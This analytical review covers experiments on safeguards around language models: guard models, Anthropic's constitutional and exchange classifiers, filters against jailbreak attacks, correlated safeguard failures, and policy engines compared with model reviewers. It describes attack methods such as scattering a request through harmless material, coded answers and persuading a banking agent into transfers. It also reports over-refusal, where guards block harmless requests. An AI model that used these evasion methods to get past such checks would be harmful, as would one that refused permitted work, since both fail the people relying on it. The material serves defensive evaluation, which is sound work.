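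Bandara and colleagues tested it on a supermarket supply chain with four agents and seven rules. They ran each of four scenarios ten times, varying the wording, and the agents made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs. In one scenario an agent planned a $45,000 order, although a rule required human approval above $10,000. It referred the order to a person in nine of the ten runs. In the other run it had the correct rule in its context and identified the conflict, but still reached the wrong conclusion. A policy engine that received the amount as a number would have stopped the order every time.

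With 40 runs, an observed error rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 17%. The researchers conclude that governance built into an agent's reasoning gives more consistent compliance than outside enforcement, but they didn't test outside enforcement. They ran the agent without governance only to compare speed, and found that the extra reasoning added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. Their better argument is that a model can apply the purpose of a rule to a case its author did not foresee, which a fixed rule can't do. But they accept that the same request can get different decisions on different runs, that planted instructions might cause an agent to break a rule, and that anyone who needs certainty should put a deterministic check behind the model.

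## Experiments that add or remove a check around the same model

Klisura and colleagues did not report results for a fine-tuned model with a checker behind it. Other researchers have come closer to measuring what a check adds to a model that already refuses, by adding or removing a check around the same model and counting the outcomes that change. Nearly all of them study harmful requests, so the checks are content checks.

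### A formula for marginal contribution

Suppose that a model on its own answers a share *m* of forbidden requests. With a check in front of it, a forbidden request succeeds only if the check lets it through and the model then answers. Adding the check therefore reduces false permits by

*m* × P(check blocks | model would answer).

The second factor is the check's block rate on forbidden requests that the model would have answered. Blocking a request that the model would have refused anyway changes nothing, so the check's accuracy over all forbidden requests can be a poor guide to what it adds.

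The same calculation applies to false denials. If the model answers a share *a* of legitimate requests, the check raises the false denial rate by *a* times the share of those requests that it blocks.

If a model answers 10% of forbidden requests and a check misses 10% of forbidden requests, the share that gets past both depends on how much their failures overlap. If the failures are unrelated, 1% get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the model and the check fail on exactly the same requests, 10% still succeed and the check adds nothing. If they never fail on the same request, none succeeds. Testing the model and the check separately would give the same results in all three cases.

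Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for any two safeguards that covers the cases in between. If the check misses a share *c* of forbidden requests, and ρ is the correlation between its failures and the model's, then

P(both fail) = *mc* + ρ√(*m*(1 − *m*)*c*(1 − *c*)).

In the example, with a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of forbidden requests succeed, over five times as many as if the failures were unrelated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the usual case for several layers by comparison with nuclear safety, where engineers expect some protections to fail and rely on the others. How much the other layers help depends on the correlation, ρ, which has to be measured.

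### Jev in front of a small model

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports enough counts to work out the overlap. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for whatever judgment a developer specifies. The researchers had it score prompts for harmfulness and blocked those that scored 0.5 or more. They put Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, behind it. They used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to choke an opponent in judo.

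They generated one answer to each prompt with randomness turned off, then used Jev's scores to work out which answers each system would have delivered. Both systems share these answers, so any difference between them comes from the check.

Without Jev, the model answered 527 of the 720 harmful-labelled prompts. With Jev, it answered 17. The published counts give the full overlap:

| | Jev let it through | Jev blocked it | Total |
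|---|---|---|---|
| **Model would answer** | 17 | 510 | 527 |
| **Model would refuse** | 5 | 188 | 193 |
| **Total** | 22 | 698 | 720 |

The model refused 5 of the 22 prompts that got past Jev (23%), about the same rate as when it was given all 720 prompts without Jev and refused 193 (27%). If Jev's failures and the model's were unrelated, we would expect the model to answer about 16 of the 22, and it answered 17, so the correlation is close to zero. But 22 prompts is a very small sample, and 5 refusals in 22 is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 10% to 43%.

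The pooled rate also combines two collections of prompts with different refusal rates. The model refused 33% of the 520 prompts from AdvBench, which are mostly blunt requests, but only 11% of the 200 from XSTest, which resemble safe prompts. Of the 22 prompts that Jev missed, 19 came from XSTest. At its usual rate for each collection, the model would have refused about three of the 22. It refused five, and a difference of two is too small to conclude much from.

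Jev blocked 698 harmful-labelled prompts, but the model would have refused 188 of those by itself, so only 73% of the blocks changed the outcome. Without Jev, the model refuses 193 prompts, but Jev would have blocked all but five of those. A safeguard's marginal contribution depends on which other safeguards are already there, so we can't add up the separate contributions to get the effect of the whole system.

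On the safe prompts, refusals rose from 3 to 27 of 250 (10.8%), and Jev caused all 24 of the extra ones. One of the original three was actually an answer that the refusal-detection software counted as a refusal by mistake. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer prompts that look dangerous, so the rate of false denials there should be much lower.

The study's main weakness is that the model rarely refused on its own. The name Qwen2.5-1.5B, without the suffix "Instruct", is also the developer's name for the base version, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. If the researchers ran that version, their experiment involved almost no trained refusal.

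A gain of this size may not carry over to a strongly trained model. If such a model answered only 14 of the 720 harmful-labelled prompts, a check could prevent at most 14 answers. Jev missed 22 prompts, so it could conceivably miss all 14. Jev's false denials would stay just as common unless the stronger model already refused the same safe prompts.

Software counted a response as "answered" if it was not empty and contained none of 14 refusal phrases, so an answered request also did not necessarily produce harmful help. One of the researchers read 40 randomly chosen answers that the model gave without Jev, and judged 34 harmful and 6 safe. The researchers did not do the same for the 17 answers that got past Jev.

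#### Adding a check on the answer

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a milder rule. Jev blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. For scores in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev scored that answer without the prompt. This system answered 40 harmful-labelled prompts and refused 10 safe ones. Without the review of answers, it would have answered 47 harmful-labelled prompts and refused 4 safe ones.

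False denials fell from 27 to 10 with the two-stage design, but a single threshold of 0.765 on the prompt also gave 10, and it let the model answer fewer harmful-labelled prompts (4.6% against 5.6%). When the researchers tuned all the thresholds together, the two-stage design did slightly better, at 3.9%. That advantage disappeared when they tuned on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. In that test, both designs also refused 14% of safe prompts, although the researchers had tuned them to refuse at most 10%.

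### Classifiers around a safety-trained model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested checks around models that already had refusal training. They work at Anthropic, which makes both the models and the classifiers. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. They then used these examples to train one classifier that checks the prompt before generation and another that checks the answer during generation.

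The company then paid *red-teamers*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on serious attempts. No submitted attack got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. This shows that the whole system was hard to defeat, but it doesn't show which part of the system was responsible.

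To separate the parts' effects, the researchers tested a random 10% of the red-teamers' prompts on versions of the system with different safeguards.

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| **Model without refusal training** | about 16% |
| **Model with refusal training** | about 14% |
| **The same, with the input classifier** | 2% |
| **The same, with input and output classifiers** | 0.5% |

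The input classifier is an authorisation step, and it stopped roughly six of every seven attacks that had got past trained refusal. If it had failed on the same prompts as the model, the attack success rate would have stayed at 14%. This is much better evidence than the Jev study that a content check can add protection to a model with refusal training.

Refusal training looks weak in the table partly because the prompts came from red-teamers who were trying to get past it, so the sample contains few of the blunt requests that it handles well. The sequence also adds the training first, so it does not show how much the training would contribute with the classifiers already in place.

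The classifiers in this test were a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for real use. Blocking 44% of prompts at random would have cut the attack success rate from 14% to about 8%. The prototype did much better, but part of its effect came from blocking so much. An improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic and let even fewer of the sampled attacks succeed, although no red-teamer had tried to defeat that version specifically.

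In a second experiment, the researchers trained smaller classifiers to block information on chemical weapons. They generated attacks automatically, kept those that worked on a model without refusal training, and tested 5,681 that used techniques the classifiers had not been trained on. Of these, 86% succeeded against the safety-trained model alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded when the classifiers were added. Refusals on 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a larger increase on questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

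Refusal training let through about 14% of attacks in the first experiment and 86% in the second. The models were slightly different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but most of the gap probably comes from the choice of attacks. So no single figure describes how much a check adds to refusal training, even for one family of models.

The red-teaming also exposed a fault in enforcement that a test of the classifier's decisions alone would have missed. In one apparently successful attack, the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the surrounding software kept delivering up to 128 more tokens.

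### Requests that become clear only in the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material, so that it was recognisable only once the model put the pieces together. They could also get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the request.

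A check before generation has difficulty catching the first kind of attack, because the model decodes the disguised request after the check has made its decision. Cunningham and colleagues found that these requests often became detectable once the model started to answer. The impossibility theorem of Ball and colleagues concerns a similar difficulty, but with much more artificial disguises.

They therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which first evaluates the prompt, then evaluates the prompt and answer together as the model generates the answer. It was the same kind of classifier they already used for prompts, and it worked without special training when given the answer as well.

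Red-teamers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the old design, which had separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. A serious failure was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The exchange classifier failed about half as often per query.

The comparison is weaker than you would expect from the number of queries, because it depends on only 15 failures. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still have two failures or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. The designs also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers do not expect this to matter much, since they believe the robustness of the whole system depends mainly on its classifiers. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read answers than the old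 output classifier did, so context was not the only thing that changed.

Two later versions used less compute by having a lightweight classifier decide which exchanges a more compute-intensive one should examine. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe on the guarded model's activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

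| System | Serious failures per 100,000 queries | Refusals in production traffic | Cost relative to the old design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate input and output classifiers** | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100% |
| **Exchange classifier** | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150% |
| **Two external classifiers in sequence** | 0.88 | 0.036% | 28% |
| **Probe, then external classifier** | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The failure rate for the final system comes from a single failure in about 198,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare the system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues reported. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the drop did not come from the new architecture.

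The 0.05% is not a false-denial rate either, because some of the flagged requests were presumably forbidden and the model might have refused others by itself. The researchers measured the rate in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without affecting what users receive.

These experiments do not include a system with only an input check, so they don't show exactly how much worse one would be, but they do give good reasons not to rely on one. In the earlier ablation, the output classifier cut the attacks that had got past the input check from 2% to 0.5%, and after attackers had adapted, Anthropic moved to a design that monitors the whole answer. However, disguising an attack also makes the model's answers less accurate. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer.

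### Attacks on whole pipelines

Most published attacks were tested only against a model, but real attackers usually face filters too. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ten known attacks on seven models and put both the prompts and the answers through six filters. They used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic.

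An automated attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral 7B without filters. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, detected 87% of these prompts, and when it also checked the answers, 8% passed both checks. It detected fewer prompts, 43%, from an attack that disguises the request as a programming task. Checking the answers as well reduced the share that passed from 57% to 20%.

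Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated how well such attacks succeed in practice. That seems right for attacks designed to beat only the model, as most of these were. But an attacker who knows about the filter can design a prompt to get past it too.

The *pass rate* in this study counts every harmful request that gets past both filters, including those that the model then refuses. The success rate of attacks on the whole pipeline is the share of requests that both pass the filters and get the model to comply. If the model complies with a share *m* of requests and the filters pass a share *c*, the success rate lies between *m* + *c* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *m* and *c*. For the rewriting attack on Mistral, that range is 6% to 8%. For a similar attack on GPT-4o, the model complied 54% of the time and Llama Guard passed 48% of requests,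 so the range is 2% to 48%.

The researchers found that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B resisted most attacks, but the prompts and answers in the attacks that succeeded tended to be harder for filters to detect. This makes the higher end more likely for well-trained models. If the pattern holds generally, a check will look more useful when tested around a weakly trained model than around a strong one. This is a second reason not to apply the Jev result to current assistants.

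Some of the low pass rates came from filters that block too much. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, caught nearly every attack but also flagged every harmless request. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter, flagged 14% of the harmless requests, and Llama Guard flagged 6%. A few entries in the published tables also contradict each other, though the broad pattern does not depend on them. For one attack on GPT-4o, PromptGuard is listed as catching 99% of prompts while 29% passed both of its checks, which is impossible.

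### Safeguards that fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied why safeguards fail on the same requests. They put seven safeguards, one at a time, around Vicuna 7B, an older and weakly trained model. They tested each combination on 100 harmful requests, using an automated attack that adapted its prompts to each safeguard.

Two safeguards may fail on the same requests because they share a weakness or because those requests are easy to get answered. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers first ran the same attack several times with no safeguard. Successes in one run correlated with those in another at 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation between their failures that exceeded 0.62 by a margin the experiment could reliably detect. Among pairs without the guard model, adjusting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the correlation.

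So the shared failures don't prove that the safeguards share a mechanism. Whatever their cause, the failures are just as damaging to an operator who faces the same mix of requests. But if they happen because the requests are difficult, replacing one safeguard with a different design may not help much.

The guard model was the only safeguard with a large effect, reducing successful attacks from 74% to 3%. A second method of attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort, still succeeded against it 19% of the time. Five of the other six safeguards, including two probes and a system prompt that encouraged the model to refuse, made no measurable difference to the first attack. One of the probes separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but it blocked none of the prompts that the attack had adapted to it.

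Safeguards that stop few attacks can still cause false denials. The researchers predicted from separate measurements that the full set of seven safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Attacks on the full set also succeeded more often than expected from the separate measurements, wherever the data allowed a comparison.

#### Two models or a model and a rule

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks that can block an AI agent's actions fail together. These checks run after generation, but the same arithmetic applies to checks before it. Two language models judged 560 actions that should have been blocked, and each missed 10.5% of them. If their failures were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions. In fact, both missed the same 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

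One of those judges did much better when combined with a set of fixed text patterns. The patterns alone missed 13.4%, while the two together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. The patterns matched only the wording of the action, so they were not a permission check. Developers had added patterns after seeing failures on some of the test cases, which makes the patterns look better than they are. The patterns missed over half of the cases from an outside collection. The test also included no attacks on the checks, and an attacker who knew the patterns could avoid them.

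Yang also found that a check's accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. An extra set of patterns for cloud software cut the first set's misses by a fifth, but the model judges together were already stopping every forbidden action it newly caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of forbidden actions alone, yet it caught a few that groups of three judges had missed.

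Two guard models may fail together because they learned from similar data. Developers often use safety-trained models to write training examples, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) links a bias in several guard models to refusal patterns in such data. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and an external classifier were less similar than those of two external classifiers, even though all had learned from the same kind of data. Checks may therefore be less likely to fail together if they read different evidence than if they only run as separate programs.

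### Misleading context and false denials

Benchmarks usually give a guard model a short request on its own. In many products, software adds documents to the request for the main model to use. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the guard reads those documents too. The study added harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and compared the verdicts of five guards with and without the passages.

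Guards changed their verdict on the request in 10.9% of cases on average, with individual guards ranging from 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of these changes were from right to wrong, so the guard accepted a harmful request it had previously caught. Verdicts on answers changed in 8.4% of cases. Adding just one document caused most of the effect, and asking the guard to reason for longer helped only a little.

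An operator can avoid much of this by checking the user's request before the software adds anything to it. That check will miss anything harmful in the added documents, so they need a separate check. The main model still has to read everything, and She and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding documents made models less safe even when the documents were harmless. The same context may therefore weaken both trained refusal and the guard, although She and colleagues did not measure whether the two failed on the same requests.

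Checks on the request alone also cause false denials. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, point out that a model may answer a risky question with a warning or legal advice, and that blocking the question withholds this harmless answer. They studied models that read images as well as text. In one comparison, they retrained an existing detector of harmful inputs to predict whether the answer would be harmful instead. On the model LLaVA, this reduced the share of cases it blocked when the answer would have been harmless from 63% to 11%, but raised the share of harmful answers it missed from 0.3% to 9.5%.

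Those harmless answers include refusals, and the user loses very little when a check blocks a request that the model would have refused. The fairer test uses the safe prompts from XSTest, to which Li and Zhan added generated images. LLaVA refused between 74% and 100% of these prompts with the existing guardrails, and 58% with Li and Zhan's own detector, which reads activations while the model answers. Both checks on requests and checks on answers can therefore do badly on harmless prompts that look dangerous, but this is not a clean comparison between the two, because most of the existing guardrails also read activations.

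*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tests guards on a system that writes research reports with OpenAI's o4-mini. Adding a guard on the input raised the share of harmful requests that the system handled safely from 32.4% to 45.1%, and lowered wrongful refusals from 13.7% to 6.4%. Adding guards at later stages raised the share handled safely to 53.7% and left wrongful refusals at about 6.5%. A check that can only block requests can't reduce wrongful refusals, because it can't make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. So unless the fall in wrongful refusals was noise, the input guard must also have changed how the system handled the requests it let through, and its effect can't be credited to blocking alone.

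## Permission checks by ordinary software compared with model reviewers

The experiments that add or remove a check mostly use checks on harmful content. When the rule is instead about who may do what, a company can write it formally and let a policy engine apply it, or give the rule and the facts to a language model and ask for a decision. The best model reviewers now agree with policy engines on nearly all such decisions, so the case for an engine depends less on accuracy than on consistency, cost and resistance to persuasion.

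### How an engine decides the refund

One of the cases that Jing and colleagues wrote is a $75 refund to the customer's original card, for an accepted return, under an active delegation worth up to $100. *Before the Tool Call* sets out a procedure that could decide it. In that design every AI agent has a "passport", a signed record of what it may do, but the steps would be the same for an employee. The company's software sends the engine the subject (the employee), the action (a refund), the resource (the order) and the details (75 US dollars, accepted return). The engine looks up the employee's record and works through six steps, stopping at the first failure:

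1. Is the record active? If not, deny.
2. Does the record list refunds among the permitted operations? If not, deny.
3. Does the company have a policy for refunds? If the engine finds none, deny.
4. Did the company verify the employee's identity as thoroughly as the policy requires? If not, deny.
5. Does the refund break a rule in the policy? The published example has three rules, on the amount, the currency and the stated reason. Since 75 is below 100 and the other two details are acceptable, the refund passes.
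6. If nothing has failed, allow.

When the manager revokes the delegation, the record changes and the same refund fails at step 1 or 2, although nobody has edited the policy. None of the three example rules checks that the money goes back to the original card, so a company that wants this check has to add a fourth rule.

Other engines decide by following relationships. In one public example for OpenFGA, an open-source engine, Diana is recorded as the submitter of an expense claim. Under the policy, submitters may edit a claim, and anyone who may edit it may also view it. The engine therefore allows Diana to view the claim by following the links from submitter to editor to viewer.

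### Model reviewers with the same policy and evidence

Jing and colleagues tested eight model reviewers on their 160 written requests, and only Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard made no mistakes. Both received the authorisation policy, unlike Qwen3Guard, which let through 72 of the 80 forbidden requests. Nemotron, a content-safety model from NVIDIA, also received the policy but still let through 58.

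In the test on 1,215 public examples from OpenFGA and another engine, Cedar, the models had to apply policies written in the engines' own formal languages.

| Reviewer | Correct | False permits (of 448) | False denials (of 767) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 99.1% | 1 | 10 |
| **GPT-OSS Safeguard** | 84.2% | 12 | 174 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 69.4% | 261 | 111 |

Safeguard also failed to return a usable decision on six requests. The engines supplied the correct answers, so they would automatically score 100%. The test measures how well a model reproduces an engine's decisions and can't detect a policy that doesn't match what its author intended. The models may also have seen some of these public examples in training.

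Safeguard denied Diana access to her own expense claim because it missed the indirect permission. Qwen3.5-27B's one false permit let a user called Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it, although the policy gives document owners no rights over the folder. Mistakes like these are easy to make when reading a policy, but an engine that searches the stored relationships will not make them.

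A model reviewer can also make different decisions on the same request. Jing and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B three times on the same 160 requests, with some randomness in its answers, asking only for a decision. It allowed 3 forbidden requests in the first run, none in the second and 14 in the third. An operator could turn the randomness off, but changing the review format also changed decisions. With randomness off, the model allowed the $75 refund when asked only for a decision, but denied it when also asked to set out the requirements and evidence in a fixed format.

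Accuracy also takes computation. In the test on formal policies, Qwen3.5-27B typically wrote about 2,700 tokens per decision, mostly reasoning. The engine in *Before the Tool Call* took about 53 milliseconds, including looking up the record and signing the result.

### Blocked requests that nobody denied

In its first structured review, Qwen3.5-9B stopped 58 forbidden requests without producing a usable decision. When Jing and colleagues repeated that review three times, the model again failed often, with between 117 and 124 of the 160 outputs unusable each time. For Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode off, the number was 48 to 50. Almost all the failures in the first run were syntax errors in the lists of evidence that the smaller model had to write. The models had not run out of space.

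Unusable outputs can make a reviewer look stricter than it is. In the three repeated runs, the smaller model allowed one or two forbidden requests, but most of its outputs were unusable. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, every decision became usable, and the model allowed six forbidden requests in one run, none in another and three in the third. Testers therefore need to record denials and failed reviews separately.

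Engines have a similar problem. *Before the Tool Call* reports 2,419 denials in its main test, 173 of them because the request had missing or malformed fields. The engine logged these under their own code, so an auditor could at least separate them from the rest.

### The cost of a second model reviewer

As a second reviewer behind Qwen3.5-27B, Safeguard removed one false permit but vetoed 171 legitimate requests. It denied 166 of them and failed to produce a usable decision on the other five. Jing and colleagues calculate that, on this mix of requests, the second reviewer is worth having only if one false permit does more harm than 171 false denials. Forbidden requests made up 37% of the test. If they were 1% of traffic and the error rates stayed the same, the break-even figure would be about 9,900. These figures are very rough because they depend on a single removed false permit.

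When the first reviewer is weak, adding a second removes many more false permits for each legitimate approval lost. Adding Qwen3.5-27B behind Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 false permits, along with eight legitimate approvals.

When violations are rare, most of a single reviewer's blocks can also be mistaken. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent's action fits its task. The best locally run model caught 98% of malicious actions but also blocked roughly 10% to 20% of harmless ones. If 1% of actions were malicious and the false-alarm rate were 10%, only about one block in eleven would be correct. Ge puts the share of correct blocks at 22.7%, but that would require a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

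### An engine under attack

*Before the Tool Call* tested its engine in a public contest. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers, and the engine checked each transfer that the agent proposed. By March 2026 the contest had produced 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. At the easiest of five levels, where the policy allowed almost anything, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). At the hardest level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

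The second result is much less impressive than it sounds because the hardest level's policy allowed the agent no operations and set a spending limit of $0, so every transfer was forbidden. Disconnecting the payment tool would have had the same effect. The contest also included no legitimate transfers, so nobody can calculate how often the engine would wrongly block one. Participants chose their own levels, but this matters little when the hardest level's policy forbids every transfer.

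The contest does support the narrower claim that persuading the model didn't change the engine's decision. Participants repeatedly convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and the model proposed it. Nobody found a way around the hook that sends each proposed transfer to the engine. Uchi Uchibeke, the author, founded the company that develops the engine and runs the contest, so an independent test would be useful.

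At the easiest level, the model proposed no transfer in 202 of the 788 attempts. *Before the Tool Call* attributes this to the model's training. If that is right, the model stopped about a quarter of the attempts on its own, and an engine could have added protection only in the other three quarters.

### Adding an engine to a system-prompt policy

Two studies of simulated customer service give better evidence of how much an engine adds. Both used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a written company policy in its prompt and has tools that change bookings or orders. In the airline tasks, the tools carry out any well-formed instruction, even one the policy forbids.

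Reddy, Challaram and Basu (*Reason Less, Verify More*, 2026) wrote four short programs that check a proposed change against the database before it happens. One blocks a cancellation unless the booking's fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make it eligible. With these checks, the share of airline tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. Blocking forbidden changes can raise the success rate because the agent gets an explanation and can try something else.

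Nearly all the gain came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another of the four checks was right only 5% of the time, so writing a rule in ordinary software doesn't guarantee that it's a good one. The checks also added little in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden changes.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn the written policy into software rules, then measured how many of the agent's changes broke the policy.

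| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline** | 234 of 353 changes (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| **Retail** | 188 of 611 changes (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

From these totals, compliant changes fell slightly for the airline, from 119 to 113, and rose in retail from 423 to 542. So the rules did not cut violations simply by stopping the agent from acting. However, the original violation rate depends on how one reads the policy. If the policy lets a customer confirm several changes at once, the airline agent's rate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%.

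The agent in this experiment was an open model with 26 billion parameters, and it had the policy in its prompt throughout. Yu and colleagues also built their own version of a rival design in which a model reviews each change. This version made simulations take 74% longer on average, whereas the software rules took only microseconds.

### What carries over to a check before generation

All of these engines check an action after the model has proposed it, but the timing does not affect the decision if the inputs are the same. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) confirmed this for a similar deterministic check, which made identical decisions on 2,975 actions whether it ran before each action or on the completed record. The findings about consistency and resistance to persuasion should therefore hold for an engine that runs before the model, if it receives the same facts.

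The permission engine may not have the refund amount, or the record of an earlier refund, until the assistant opens the order. When an employee writes only "refund whichever of my customer's orders arrived late", the engine can already stop the request if her delegation has been revoked, but it can't compare the amount with her limit until the assistant has found the order. A company that wants both checks therefore needs to call the engine twice, once before the model runs and again before the refund goes through.

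One advantage of an early check is that it gives anyone studying the system a decision for every attempt. The engine in the banking contest recorded no decision for the 202 attempts in which the model proposed nothing. An engine placed before the model would have had to decide on all 788 attempts.

### How quickly a new rule takes effect

A common argument for a separate check is that a company can change its rules without retraining the model. Katalshov, Shvetsova and colleagues (2026) claim in *Decoupling Intelligence from Governance* that their system, the Agreement Validation Interface (AVI), cuts the time to enforce a new rule from hours to under five seconds.

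AVI stores each rule as a sentence and a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each incoming question into a list of the same kind, and a rule applies if the two lists are similar enough. AVI then adds that rule to the model's system prompt, with instructions not to reveal the restricted information. Even a "blocked" question normally reaches the model, which writes the refusal. AVI is therefore a content check combined with a system-prompt policy, not a policy engine.

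The five seconds cover only the time to store a new rule. With drafting, human review and testing, Katalshov and colleagues put the whole change at about ten minutes. They compare this with an estimated 10 to 24 hours for fine-tuning, which they did not carry out. They also describe the gain as about 1,440-fold, but 10 to 24 hours is only 60 to 144 times as long as ten minutes.

AVI works by putting a rule in the prompt, so it should be compared with editing a system prompt by hand, not with fine-tuning. An operator can make such an edit just as quickly. AVI's likely advantage over a plain prompt is that it can choose a few relevant rules from a thousand.

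A rule that takes effect quickly may still not be obeyed. In the main test, the model avoided giving out restricted figures in 83.2% of its answers with AVI, so about one answer in six still broke the new rule. Without AVI it avoided them in 63.7%, often because it hedged anyway. The scoring is uncertain, since another language model did it and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human ones. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judge found violations in 77% of the cases in a validation sample, while two human annotators found them in 20%.

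#### The perfect detection scores

Katalshov and colleagues report perfect precision and recall for the part of AVI that matches questions to rules. They tested it on 150 questions about company finances, each paired with an invented rule forbidding the answer. The set contained no permitted questions, so false alarms were impossible, and a program that flagged everything would also have scored perfectly.

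The paper's own failure analysis also casts doubt on the recall. It attributes 18 of the 75 non-compliant answers to questions that matched no rule, which could not have happened if the filter had caught every question.

A second test did include permitted requests, with 136 provocative and 65 acceptable questions in Russian. AVI flagged 134 of the provocative questions but also 62 of the acceptable ones, a false-positive rate of 95%. The researchers found afterwards that a stricter threshold would have lowered this rate to about 31% while still catching at least 95% of the provocative questions. They chose that threshold using the same questions, so it might do worse on new ones.

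#### Testing a rule change on an engine

Once the company has distributed an edited rule, an engine applies it to the next request. However, the facts that the engine checks can be out of date. The engine in *Before the Tool Call* keeps temporary copies of its passports to save time, and a system that does this could keep approving refunds after a revocation until it refreshes the copy.

Mistakes take effect just as quickly. Yu and colleagues looked for them by replaying new rules over records of past work. In one domain, they found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of one kind of action in runs where the agent had done its job properly. Jing and colleagues recommend a stricter test, in which a company fixes a list of legitimate requests in advance and checks that each one still succeeds after a change. Checking only the total can miss new refusals. When they repaired the output format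 of Qwen3.5-9B, the number of legitimate requests it completed rose from 60 with a bare decision to 71, but two requests that had previously succeeded were now refused, including the $75 refund.

### Audit records

*Before the Tool Call* describes a system that writes a signed record of every decision, with the requested action, its details, the time and a code for the reason. If an employee disputes a refusal, the company can see from the record that the delegation was inactive. The decision depends only on the inputs and the rule, so an auditor who has both can rerun the engine and should get the same result.

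A model reviewer can also write reasons, but those reasons are harder to rely on. Jing and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B label their 200 written cases and quote the evidence for each decision. In 49 of the responses, at least one quotation did not match the source word for word. Some of these may be harmless copying errors, but an auditor would have to check them all.

The log needs protection too. Ge examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and found that it kept its logs in an ordinary folder where a compromised agent could alter or delete them. Ge proposes a separate store where software can only add entries. A signature helps reveal an altered entry, but it does not show whether the facts in that entry were true when the engine used them.

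### Rules, facts and requests still need interpretation

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based check, warns that a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact can still produce a wrong decision. The company's written policy also has to be turned into formal rules, and language models are increasingly used to do this.

Yu and colleagues found that models often make mistakes when turning written policy into rules. Their software checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for retail. One clause told agents to authenticate the customer before taking any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated. A person would understand what the clause meant, but an engine would have applied the rule exactly and locked out every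 customer.

Software can catch a rule that makes its own condition impossible to meet, but it can't easily tell when a rule has lost part of its meaning. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a check that translates formal rules back into ordinary language and compares them with the original. The check found 26 of 31 errors. In the five it missed, the rule dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. In the refund case, a rule with such an error could let employees issue refunds without requiring that the delegation be active.

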